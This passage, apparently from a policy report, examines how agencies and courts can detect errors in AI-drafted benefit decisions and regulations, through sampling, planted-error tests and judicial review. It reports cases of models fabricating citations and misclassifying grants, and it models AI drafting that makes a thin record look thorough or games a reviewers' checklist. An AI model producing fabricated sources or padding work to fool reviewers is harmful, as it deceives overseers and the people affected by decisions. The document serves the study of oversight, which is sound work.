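These totals could hide a real effect. AI may help some people win while leading others to send in weak cases, or it may replace a charity that would have written the same letter. Agencies could find out by asking people whether they used AI for their appeal and comparing results among similar cases. They would also need to count how many people in each group had a lawyer or an adviser, since people who seek one kind of help may be more likely to seek another.

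Delays are already long enough to discourage people from complaining. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), 71,000 requests to reconsider PIP decisions were waiting for an answer in October 2026, as were 88,500 for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. At the rate it worked in the spring, DWP would take about ten weeks to clear the PIP cases, even if nobody else complained.

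## What does random-sample review find?

Based on appeal figures alone, the error rate for Medicare Advantage denials could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. A random sample would narrow that range quickly. If qualified reviewers redid 400 randomly chosen denials and found 80 of them wrong, the error rate for all denials would probably be between 16% and 24%, no matter how many million denials there were. Sampling also finds errors in the applicant's favor, which hardly anyone reports.

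But reviewing a sample exposes only the errors that reviewers recognize and are willing to count, and large American programs have had serious trouble with both.

### How a sample becomes an estimate

Suppose an agency wants to know how many of its AI-drafted benefit letters are wrong. A sound review has five steps:

1. **Define the error.** Reviewers must know in advance whether a misspelled name counts, or only a mistake that changed the outcome.
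2. **Draw the sample.** Every letter needs a known chance of selection, so a manager can't hand over the tidiest files.
3. **Review blind.** The reviewer works from the original evidence and decides the case before reading the letter, since a fluent letter may persuade someone who reads it first.
4. **Estimate the rate and its uncertainty.** Three errors in 150 files suggest a rate of 2%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. Twelve errors in 600 files also suggest 2%, with a range of about 1% to 3.5%.
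5. **Act.** The agency corrects the faulty letters, searches for the same mistake elsewhere and changes whatever caused it.

A simple formula gives the chance that a sample will contain an error at all. If a share *p* of the letters have an error, one random letter is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random letters are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one error in the sample is therefore

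1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Errors among all letters | Share of errors that reviewers recognize | Chance that 150 files reveal at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 95% |
| 2% | Half | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | All | 1.5% |

In the middle row, reviewers can see only half of the 2%, so *p* becomes 0.01. For the rare error in the last row, the agency would need to read about 30,000 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example.

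The formula also helps interpret a sample in which reviewers find no errors. If they recognize every error, a clean sample of 150 makes an error rate above 2% unlikely, but if they recognize only half, that threshold rises to 4%.

### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals is the highest level of appeal inside the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Board of Veterans' Appeals*. Most of its cases concern disability payments. A veteran who loses there can appeal to an independent court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

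The Board set up a quality review program in 1998 to measure accuracy and reduce remands, in which the court sends a case back to be decided again. A team of full-time staff attorneys read a random 5% to 10% of the judges' draft decisions before the Board issued them. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft.

By choosing drafts for review at random, the Board had unintentionally set up an experiment. The reviewed cases differed from the others only by chance, so any later difference between the groups would show the effect of the review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) followed nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office and come to suspect that its work wasn't helping veterans.

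In one study, review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. The estimates were precise, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

During much of this time the Board reported accuracy of 91% to 95%. It reported 94% for 2018, when its output rose from 52,661 cases to 85,288. But when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had judged free of error, the court sent back nearly three quarters of them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019).

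Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of all the Board's decisions were wrong. Nor does a remand mean that the veteran should have won. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers for SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, reports that the Board's reviewers identified defective reasoning at one sixth of the rate that the court did. Both groups were judging the same decisions, so the choice of cases can't explain that gap.

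Reported accuracy stayed high largely because the reviewers counted errors so leniently. Their leniency also limited what the memos could achieve, because reviewers who object to only 6% of the drafts they read can improve at most 6% of them, even if every judge accepts every memo. The Board's performance score also came from these reviews, and each error the reviewers recorded lowered it. Ho and colleagues conclude that the program's failure was "likely by design." *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the program to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

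Changing the definition of an error can have a large effect on the measured accuracy rate, even when no one is being dishonest. GAO (2002), Congress's audit office, calculated that the Board's accuracy for 2001 would have been 92% instead of 87% if the Board had ignored formatting mistakes in its decisions. GAO thought the higher figure was fairer because the court would not send a case back over its format.

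The experiment compared reviewed cases with unreviewed ones, so it would have missed any benefit that reached both equally. The Board also used what reviewers found to train its staff, which could have made all the judges more careful, but the court's high remand rate gives little sign that it did.

The program continued after the study, with many of the same weaknesses. Curda (2023) told Congress in *VA Disability Benefits* that reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors and needed the agreement of their chief and most of the review team before sending a judge any feedback. In fiscal year 2022, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the newer of the Board's two appeal systems, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. GAO estimated from this sample that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions may have contained errors.

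Some of those errors may never have reached a veteran, but the Board couldn't tell. Judges were free to ignore the memos, and nobody tracked whether they made the corrections. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined.

From 2019 to 2022 the court sent back more than 80% of appealed cases, at least in part. About three quarters of the reasons were that the Board had not adequately explained its decisions. Board officials object that the law does not define an adequate explanation, so the court can send back almost anything, often after mediation and without a judge reviewing the case. That is a reasonable objection to using the remand rate to measure quality. But VA's own lawyers must agree to the remand in those mediated cases, and court officials told GAO that the lawyers generally acknowledge a mistake or a need for more information.

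AI drafting could make the remand rate harder to interpret. Explanations written by a language model would probably satisfy the court more often than those written by a judge who must decide 25 to 30 cases a week. Remands would then fall, whether or not anyone had weighed the medical evidence correctly.

### Checking the facts behind food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, uses a more demanding form of review. States check about 50,000 randomly chosen cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks about half of them, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. Reviewers interview the household and verify its circumstances from several sources, so they can discover that a payslip was missing from the file, which a lawyer who reads only the draft decision cannot do.

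The result is an estimate of the share of benefit money that states paid incorrectly. In June, USDA (2026) announced that the share for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments combined.

Complaints would miss most of the money that SNAP pays wrongly. In fiscal year 2017 the error rate was 6.30%, made up of 5.19% in overpayments and 1.11% in underpayments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. If every underpaid household had complained and won, less than a fifth of the money paid wrongly would have been corrected. The rest was in overpayments, which mostly draw no complaints.

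These figures do not measure fraud, and some of the errors were not the caseworker's fault. APHSA, an association of state human services agencies, notes that reviewers may look at a case months later, with information the caseworker never had. An agency judging a drafting model would need to count such cases separately, because the model could not have used evidence that arrived after it wrote the letter.

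SNAP reviewers also leave out small errors, with the cutoff currently at $58 a month. This is sensible when small mistakes are scattered and roughly cancel out, but errors with a shared cause may not. If a faulty prompt led states to underpay a million households by $20 a month each, those households would lose $240 million a year. None of that loss would appear in the error rate, provided nothing else was wrong with their cases.

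#### When the score matters more than the errors

For years USDA paid bonuses to the states that reported the lowest or most improved error rates, and it could fine states with high rates. States did the first round of review themselves, so they had a strong reason to find fewer errors.

Starting in 2010, several states hired a consultant, Julie Osnes, to help lower their rates. The Justice Department alleged that her recommendations "injected bias" into Louisiana's reviews and that the state then collected bonuses it had not earned. Florida's welfare department agreed to pay $17.5 million to settle similar allegations, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million*. Osnes and her company settled for $751,571.

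The problem went beyond one consultant. *FNS Quality Control Process*, an audit by the USDA's inspector general, found that states also used committees to argue away individual errors instead of improving their decisions. It concluded that the official error rate understated the true rate.

USDA stopped publishing the rate while it dealt with these problems, so there are no national figures for 2015 or 2016. The rate was 3.66% for 2014 and 6.30% for 2017. Better measurement probably explains some of the increase, but states may also have made more mistakes, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

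High error rates will soon cost states much more. Under a 2025 law, states with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their residents' food benefits, in most cases from October 2027. A state that issues $2 billion a year would owe at least $100 million if its rate reached 6%. The 50,000 reviews average only about 1,000 per state, so a state's measured rate could easily be a percentage point off by chance. A state near 6% would therefore have a strong reason to dispute every error its reviewers find. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, points out that Congress created the system in 1977 to diagnose problems, not to punish states.

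An agency could raise the score of AI-drafted letters in a similar way by giving the model the reviewers' checklist. Some of the improvement would be real, such as fewer letters citing the wrong regulation. But errors that aren't on the checklist would remain, so the score would rise faster than the quality of the letters. USDA's second review is a partial defense because it lets someone outside the state disagree with the first. Withholding part of the checklist from the people who write the prompts would be another.

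### Social Security's awards and the Insight software

The Social Security Act also requires the Social Security Administration (SSA) to look for mistaken disability awards itself. The agency must review at least half of the disability insurance awards that state offices approve and, where it can, pick the ones most likely to be wrong.

Reviewing the cases most likely to be wrong finds more errors than random sampling, but it makes the overall error rate harder to estimate. Suppose state offices approve 10,000 awards, of which 300 are wrong. Reviewers who read a random half would see about 150 of the mistakes. If they used a prediction model that placed 80% of the mistakes in the half they read, they would see 240. But 4.8% of the awards they read would be wrong, compared with 3% of all awards and 1.2% of those they did not read. To estimate the overall rate, the agency would also need to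 review a small random sample of the awards the model did not select.

Software called Insight checks the draft decisions of SSA's judges, who hear claims that state offices have refused. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reported that Insight compared the text of a draft with SSA's records and rules, and raised any of more than 30 flags if something looked wrong. For example, it could flag a draft that cited a nonexistent regulation, or one that found the claimant able to do a job whose requirements did not match the claimant's stated abilities.

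Staff had to use Insight on decisions that gave claimants everything they asked for, but could choose whether to use it on refusals. The check was therefore compulsory where complaints are least likely. Staff had used it about 70,000 times on draft hearing decisions since October 2018. Reviewers at the Appeals Council, the agency's last level of appeal, had used it 200,000 times since August 2017.

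There was little evidence that Insight improved decisions. According to SSA's internal reports, it sped up work and reduced the number of drafts returned to staff, but the agency did not explain how it had measured this. In a survey by SSA's inspector general, 80% of respondents said Insight's flags were accurate, but only 30% said the software made processing faster. The inspector general recommended that SSA find a way to measure whether Insight was achieving its goals.

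Some false flags came from bad data. If the software misread a scanned medical term, it could raise several false flags. It also relied on a government dictionary of occupations last updated in the late 1990s, so it could compare a claimant's abilities with a job that had since changed or nearly disappeared.

Sampling is still necessary even when software checks every draft. Insight, which predates the language models that can now draft a whole decision, could find only the kinds of error that someone had written a flag for. A modern model could check far more than 30 things, but it may have blind spots that its developers don't know about. Experts who reread a random sample of the drafts that passed could discover what the software was missing.

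### Errors that repeat, and errors that hide

When many errors share a cause, finding one may let an agency correct thousands. Suppose a prompt makes a model omit the childcare deduction from 2% of 100,000 letters. A random sample of 150 letters will probably contain about three with the error. If a reviewer notices even one and the agency traces the error to the prompt, the agency can search for the other 2,000 or so and correct them all.

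All three may go unnoticed. Reviewers who see the same confidently worded sentence in letter after letter may take it for official policy, especially if they learned the rules from the same manual used to write the prompt.

A larger sample does not solve this problem. In the earlier calculation, reviewers recognized half of the errors, and 150 files gave a 78% chance of finding at least one. That assumed reviewers had a separate 50% chance of recognizing each error. Suppose instead that they have a 50% chance of understanding the childcare rule, and that they catch every error if they understand it and none if they don't. The 150 files have a 95% chance of including at least one error, so the chance of finding one is half that, or about 48%. Even if the reviewers read all 100,000 letters, it could not rise above 50%.

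A reviewer with different training, such as a lawyer who represents claimants, would help more. Reviewers could also calculate the benefit from the payslips and receipts before they see the letter, as SNAP reviewers do when they go back to the household's circumstances. Someone who knows the law well could read the prompt, which might expose the mistake before the model writes anything.

Rare errors need a different approach, called stratified sampling, in which the agency divides its decisions into groups and samples each one separately. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in a million decisions, all of them among 2,000 applicants who are both self-employed and caring for a foster child. The error rate is 1 in 10,000 overall but 1 in 20 within that group. A random sample of 60 files from the group has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error, whereas a random sample of all decisions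 would need about 30,000 files to have the same chance.

The agency must then weight each group by its share of all decisions. Suppose reviewers find three errors in the 60 unusual files and none in 150 ordinary ones. The unusual group contains only 0.2% of all decisions, so its 5% error rate adds 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. It would be wrong to report the overall rate as three errors in 210 files, or 1.4%.

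Stratified sampling works only if someone guesses which groups to examine. For AI-drafted decisions, sensible candidates include cases with unusual combinations of facts, applications in less common languages, and letters written soon after a change in the law, the prompt or the model. A purely random sample is still needed, because the next error may be in a group that nobody thought of.

### Testing the reviewers

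Qualified people can disagree widely about the same kind of case. Engstrom and colleagues report that some SSA judges granted benefits more than 90% of the time and others less than 10%. Differences in their caseloads are unlikely to fully explain a gap that wide. When reviewers disagree this much, an error rate depends partly on who reviews the cases.

An agency can measure disagreement between reviewers by having two people review the same files independently. Suppose each flags 20 of 200 files, but only 10 files are flagged by both. They agree on 180 files, but 170 of those are files that neither flagged. They agree on only a third of the 30 files that at least one of them flagged.

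The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. The second reviewer found 10 of the 20 errors that the first reviewer found, which suggests that the second reviewer catches about half of all errors. Since the second reviewer found 20 errors, there are probably about 40 in total. Together the two found 30, so both missed about 10. This estimate assumes that all the flags are correct and that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first missed as one the first found. If the reviewers share a misunderstanding, the second assumption fails and the true number of missed errors is higher.

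An agency can test reviewers more directly by planting errors. It takes copies of files that experts have already settled, inserts mistakes of the kind a model might make, and mixes the copies in with the reviewers' ordinary work. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of real luggage.

If the agency also records how often reviewers object to files that are known to be sound, it can correct its estimate:

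true error rate = (share of files flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of planted errors caught − false-flag rate).

Suppose reviewers flag 3% of real files, catch half of the planted errors and wrongly flag 1% of sound files. The estimated true error rate is (3% − 1%) ÷ (50% − 1%), or about 4.1%. If there were only 40 planted errors, the reviewers' true catch rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 66%. The true error rate could then be from about 3% to 6%, even before allowing for chance in the sample of real files.

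The planted errors should be of several kinds, because some are much easier to notice than others. Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment noticed invented details far more often than omissions, so a test that used only invented citations would overstate how well reviewers find omitted evidence. Planted errors also can't reveal a misunderstanding that the person who planted them shares.

### Accuracy scores in faster systems

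VA now decides first claims much faster, and its officials credit automation. MeriTalk reports that the department completed a record 3 million disability claims in fiscal year 2025 and put its accuracy at 94.02%, the highest in two years. If that figure is right, about 180,000 of those claims had errors.

People who help veterans with their claims are more critical. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* quotes one of them, Wesley McCauley, complaining of "very clear errors" that a brief review should have caught. Both accounts could be true, because 180,000 faulty decisions would give critics many examples even if the rate had improved. But VA's record at the Board of Veterans' Appeals is a good reason to ask what its reviewers count as an error before accepting the 94% figure.

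Supplemental claims, which veterans file with new evidence, can't show how often VA's original decisions were wrong. CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans, reports that these claims rose from 50,102 in fiscal year 2019 to 685,669 in 2025. Roughly half of them won at least something. Since the evidence was new, many of the original decisions may have been correct on the file VA had at the time.

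These figures also concern automation in general, so they do not show how accurate AI-drafted decisions are. The Department of Transportation's 2026 order requires a yearly audit of its AI policy. The auditors could check a random sample of approved drafts against the evidence behind them, and publish the number of errors and how they defined an error.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest a further comparison, in which an agency that uses AI sets aside a random group of cases for officials to decide without it. Suppose officials who work from AI drafts refuse 30% of applicants, while those who decide 500 set-aside cases on their own refuse 24%. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the drafts are probably changing the decisions. The comparison does not show which group is right, since the officials working alone may be too generous. To find out, reviewers would have to redo some cases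 from both groups without knowing which had involved AI.

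## Do courts correct the reasoning in AI-drafted rules?

An agency's own reviewers may find a bad argument in a rule but usually can't stop the agency from relying on it, whereas a US court can set aside a poorly explained rule under arbitrary-and-capricious review. This is fire-alarm oversight because judges act only when someone sues, but courts have more power than most overseers who respond to complaints.

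Judges are used to assessing explanations. They have much less experience of finding out who wrote one, and the law discourages them from asking.

### A false premise goes to court

Suppose the AI-drafted preamble of the invented pipeline rule cites a study as showing that leaks did not increase when companies inspected their pipes every three years instead of every year. The study never compared those intervals, but the agency adopts the rule anyway.

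A challenger first needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the rule causes and a court could remedy. The gas companies may know the study well, but the rule saves them money, so they have little reason to sue. A family living beside the pipeline has more reason, but the extra risk to any one house may be so small that a judge calls it speculative. A safety group can sue on behalf of members who could have sued on their own, and it is more likely than a family to have a lawyer.

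Standing is easier to show when the challenger has lost money. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), two counties and a nonprofit had lost their grants for preventing teenage pregnancy and challenged the conditions for new ones. Two of the three had not applied for the new grants, but the judge still found that they probably had standing because the conditions put their programs at a disadvantage.

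The judge next turns to the administrative record, which the agency compiles and which should contain everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The pipeline study would be in the record, so the challenger's lawyer could compare the preamble's claim with the study. The prompts would probably be missing, because agencies normally leave out internal drafts and courts generally accept this.

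Courts mainly test an agency's reasoning using the standard from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had dropped a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars, partly because it expected many people to detach the belts. The Supreme Court held that it should have explained why it did not simply require airbags. Under that test, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expertise or opinion.

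The pipeline preamble contradicts the evidence, so the challenger has a good case. The agency's lawyers can't defend the rule with a better study they find during the lawsuit, because courts consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted. But the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires judges to consider whether an error did harm. If the preamble cites four other studies that do support longer intervals, the judge may decide that the false claim made no difference.

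An unanswered comment would give the challenger a second argument. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a plan to limit pollution from 23 states. Commenters had warned that some states might drop out, and court orders later removed 12 of the 23 from the plan. The Court voted five to four to block enforcement because EPA probably had not explained why the same limits would still make sense with fewer states. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, doubted that anyone had raised this objection clearly enough.

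If an engineer had told the pipeline agency that the study did not compare inspection intervals, and the agency never responded, the challenger could rely on *Ohio*. But a language model can easily draft a reply to every comment, so AI drafting should make unanswered comments rarer. Judges would more often have to decide whether a fluent reply answers the objection.

Challengers find it hardest to prove that the stated reason was not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said that the Justice Department needed a citizenship question on the census to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court called the explanation contrived and sent the matter back, and the government then dropped the question.

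The pipeline officials might similarly have decided to relax inspections to meet a deregulation target, and then asked a model for safety arguments. The prompt would be excellent evidence of this, but without it the challenger would have only the safety arguments in the rule's preamble.

### What the challenger can't find out

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that people cannot challenge an agency's improper use of AI unless they know which rules it drafted with AI. Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules, and readers can't reliably recognize AI-written text. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the presumption of regularity reinforces this secrecy. The public has never known which employees or contractors wrote a rule, but it could once assume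 that the agency controlled the writing, and Dooling thinks AI has made that assumption untenable.

The pipeline challenger can prove the error with the study alone. Dooling's argument is much stronger when the complaint is about the process, for example that no official considered the evidence or that the stated reason was invented afterwards.

An older doctrine makes such complaints difficult even when people do all the writing. It comes from the *Morgan* cases, which arose from a long dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence. The challengers later questioned the Secretary of Agriculture under oath about how he had studied the record. In 1941 the Court said that they should not have been allowed to, because courts should not probe an official's mental processes. Challengers therefore usually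 can't ask officials whether they considered the evidence.

Courts allow exceptions if a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. But the challenger often needs the requested documents to make that showing, and the agency may already have deleted them.

In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the legal group Governing for Impact, suggests raising the issue earlier, by submitting a comment that asks whether the agency used AI, which product it used, what the prompts and outputs were, and how staff checked them. His group sent these questions to the Office of Personnel Management about a proposed rule on federal employees. Courts already require agencies to disclose the important data behind a proposal and to explain any computer model they use. Ascher acknowledges that these duties may not cover every use of AI, but thinks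 an agency would at least have to give a reasoned answer to a comment arguing that they do.

Relying on those duties is risky because judges developed much of this law themselves. Adam Crews warns that today's courts, which pay closer attention to statutory text, might ask where the APA requires such disclosure. An advocate's attempt to extend the duty to AI could then lead courts to abandon the existing duty to disclose data, according to *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, Notice & Comment's summary of a series of essays on AI and the APA.

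English courts can learn more directly how a public body made its decision, because a body facing judicial review owes the court a duty of candour. It must explain the relevant facts fully and accurately, including those that hurt its case. If the claim depended on whether an official had considered the evidence, the body would probably have to disclose that a model wrote the reasons. But the duty helps only someone who already has grounds for a claim, which must usually be brought within three months, and English law has no general duty to give reasons.

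English judges have also asked what a public body knew about its software. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached its equality duty because it had not checked whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force could be at fault without knowing that the software was biased. If courts treated drafting tools similarly, a challenger would not have to prove that the model had made a mistake before arguing that the agency never tested it.

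### Two cases that exposed AI use or suggested it

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided a challenge to a notice-and-comment rule shown to be AI-drafted. The two most informative cases concern grants.

The first case concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants that DOGE staff assessed with ChatGPT. In April 2025 the government canceled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. According to McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a DOGE employee named Justin Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it.

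ChatGPT classified a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes as related to DEI, with an explanation that summarized the project and added "#DEI". It also classified a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs as related to DEI. Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, was not told that AI had produced the explanations. Under questioning, he agreed that some made no sense. He had asked DOGE to spare grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but DOGE refused. The cancellation letters went out under his name and did not mention ChatGPT.

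In *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government at first produced a record of 27 documents. They did not show how anyone had selected the grants, and they contained nothing about AI. Judge Colleen McMahon ordered the government to hand over more, and it produced about 3,700 further documents. In an order of December 22, 2025, she found that the government had not made a good-faith review of the files of everyone involved (McMahon, 2025).

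The new evidence strengthened the grantees' case. In July 2025, before the documents came out, McMahon found that the grantees would probably win on free speech, but not on their claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority. In May 2026 they won on both, and on equal protection, a claim they had added after learning how DOGE chose which grants to cancel. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports.

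The judgment did not rest on arbitrary-and-capricious review, so it did not settle how much AI drafting that test allows. It also did not guarantee payment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon had declined in the earlier ruling to order the endowment to pay the grants because she believed only the Court of Federal Claims could issue such an order.

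The thin record helped the grantees, because 27 documents plainly could not explain 1,400 decisions. If the government had used a model to write a plausible page about each grant, the grantees would have had more trouble persuading the judge that something was missing.

The second case is *Hennepin*, in which Judge Christopher Cooper of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on August 19, 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had required programs to teach "body literacy", which it described as understanding how a healthy body works. According to a declaration for the challengers, five of the seven articles HHS cited could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and the other three resembled articles in different journals. The court called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

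Cooper did not establish that anyone had used AI, and did not need to, because the conditions had many other problems. HHS had not defined what it meant by "normalizing" teenage sex, had not dealt with evidence that abstinence-only teaching was ineffective, and had barely acknowledged that it was changing its policy. Its lawyers offered a milder reading of the conditions at the hearing, but Cooper refused to consider reasons the department had not given itself. He temporarily blocked the new policy because it was probably arbitrary. The ruling was preliminary and based on an incomplete record, and HHS had hardly defended its reasoning, so an agency that prepared more thoroughly might do better.

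### Must a person do the reasoning?

Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn government actions linked to AI, according to SEJ. Lawyers disagree about whether the use of AI would itself be the reason for overturning them.

In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel expect courts to judge a rule on its face. If the rule fits the evidence, and the agency explains it coherently and answers the significant comments, a judge will probably not investigate how the agency used AI unless something outside the rule arouses suspicion. If the explanation is inadequate, the rule will fail whether a person or a model wrote it. They add that a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons may doubt them more on learning that a model supplied them.

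Both grant cases fit this prediction. In *Hennepin*, Cooper could assess the document without knowing its author, and the apparently invented articles were one of its many defects. In the NEH case, the missing explanation gave McMahon a reason to look further.

In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis think the law already requires more. The APA requires agencies to consider the material before them, and courts require them to give the reasons on which they acted. Ascher and Lewis argue that an official who simply approves a model's choice has done neither. They cite DOGE's plan to give a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal to remove a regulation, and 0.01 seconds per public comment, or less than 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

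They also compare a language model with the mathematical models that agencies use to predict pollution or costs. An agency must explain the assumptions behind those models and defend them if challenged. By the same logic, it should explain how it chose a language model, what prompts it used and how it checked the results. The comparison works well when a language model produces an estimate that the rule depends on, but less well when an official has already worked out the argument and uses the model to improve the wording, because the argument doesn't depend on the model.

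Ascher and Lewis admit that an agency might never rely on AI as completely as they imagine. Their other arguments vary in strength. An appeals court has said that officials may breach their duty to consider comments if they depend on severely skewed staff summaries, and depending on a bad AI summary could breach the same duty. But disqualifying an official for having a closed mind requires such strong proof that, as far as Ascher and Lewis know, nobody has ever done it.

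Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, propose that courts scrutinize a rule more closely if Congress left the agency a broad choice between competing values, if AI drafted the rule or analyzed the evidence instead of retrieving documents, or if the rule affects people's rights or safety. The pipeline rule would get close scrutiny because a model drafted its justification and a mistake could kill someone, while a rule setting the format of a company's annual form would get less.

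Their approach would direct a court's limited time to the cases where errors matter most. But the court would have to know how the agency used AI, and agencies seldom disclose this. Better models also weaken their argument that AI cannot yet consider evidence and give reasons for a choice, as well as Ascher and Lewis's concern about models that struggle with long documents.

The argument from accountability does not depend on how good the models are. Someone has to decide how much extra risk to a family is acceptable in return for cheaper gas, and that person should answer for the decision. Cary Coglianese makes the related point in Notice & Comment that officials must forecast what a rule will do, and that plausible sentences are no substitute for a forecast. A model could help with the forecast, but someone would still have to compare it with actual leaks.

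Another objection is that nobody can follow how an advanced model reaches its answer. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute told a panel that this could be a problem for a court trying to decide whether an agency had reasoned properly, according to Government Executive. Judges can't observe officials' thinking either, and under the *Morgan* doctrine they aren't supposed to try. The objection is stronger when the agency cannot reproduce a result or say what information the model received, because then people can check only the written reasons.

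Jones and Ünel probably describe what most courts will do, and Ascher and Lewis make a good case that pure rubber-stamping is already unlawful. Both can be right. An agency could break the law by approving a draft that no official had thought about, and still win in court because the draft was convincing and nobody found out.

### When a long explanation stops being evidence of work

Courts have often treated a thorough record as a sign that an agency worked hard on a rule. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, explain what happens when judges can see only part of that work.

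In their model, an agency decides whether to issue a rule and how much work to do on it. The court can see some of the work, *a*(O), such as written replies to comments, but not the rest, *a*(U), such as informal conversations with engineers. Both kinds of work improve the rule's quality, *f*(*a*(O), *a*(U)), but each extra hour adds less than the one before. The burden on the agency is *c*(*a*(O) + *a*(U)), and each extra hour adds more to it than the last. The court can only uphold the rule or strike it down. It estimates the unseen work from the visible work, and upholds the rule if the expected quality makes it, in the court's view, at least as good as leaving things as they are.

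The agency keeps adding unseen work until another hour would improve the rule too little to justify the effort. If the court demands more visible work, each additional hour of either kind becomes harder to take on, so the agency does less unseen work.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose quality is 4√*a*(O) + 4√*a*(U), cost is half the square of the total work, and the court rejects any quality below 8.74.

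| Situation | Visible work | Unseen work | Quality of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No court reviews the rule | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| The agency satisfies the court | 2 | 0.59 | 8.74 |
| The agency does the same total work, split evenly | 1.30 | 1.30 | 9.11 |

Review improves the rule because the agency works harder, but the agency puts too much of that work into what the court can see. The court can't get the better rule in the last row because it can't check whether the agency did the unseen work.

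Review can also stop a useful rule. Quality minus cost for the agency is 6 without a court and about 5.4 with one. If the agency values the current situation at 5.5, it will drop the rule when there is a court. An even split would have given the agency about 5.7 and satisfied the court.

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson wrote long before language models could draft a preamble, so applying their model to AI is an inference. If a language model could make one unit of visible work look like two with no extra effort, the agency would go back to doing one unit each of visible and unseen work, and quality would fall from 8.74 to 8. The court would uphold a rule that it would have rejected if it had known how little visible work the agency had done. The agency would, however, do more unseen work than before, because it would spend less time on visible work to satisfy the court.

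Once judges realize this, they should give less weight to a long record. That would hurt an agency that did the work, unless it could prove that with evidence that is harder to generate, such as test results or the names of engineers who would confirm what they told the agency.

Suppose instead that AI does useful analysis, so that visible work is just as valuable but takes a tenth of the time. If the agency keeps the visible work at two units, it has time to raise the unseen work to about 1.5, and quality rises to about 10.5. A thorough record would still be weaker evidence that officials had thought hard, but the rule would be better. Judges can also check the contents of a record, whoever wrote it. A longer preamble contains more claims to compare with the evidence, and challengers can use models to help compare them.

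Easier drafting weakens one inference that courts draw from a record, but it does not show that AI-drafted rules are worse. To find out whether they are, researchers would need to know which rules agencies had drafted with AI, then compare how often those rules and others needed factual corrections after surviving a challenge.

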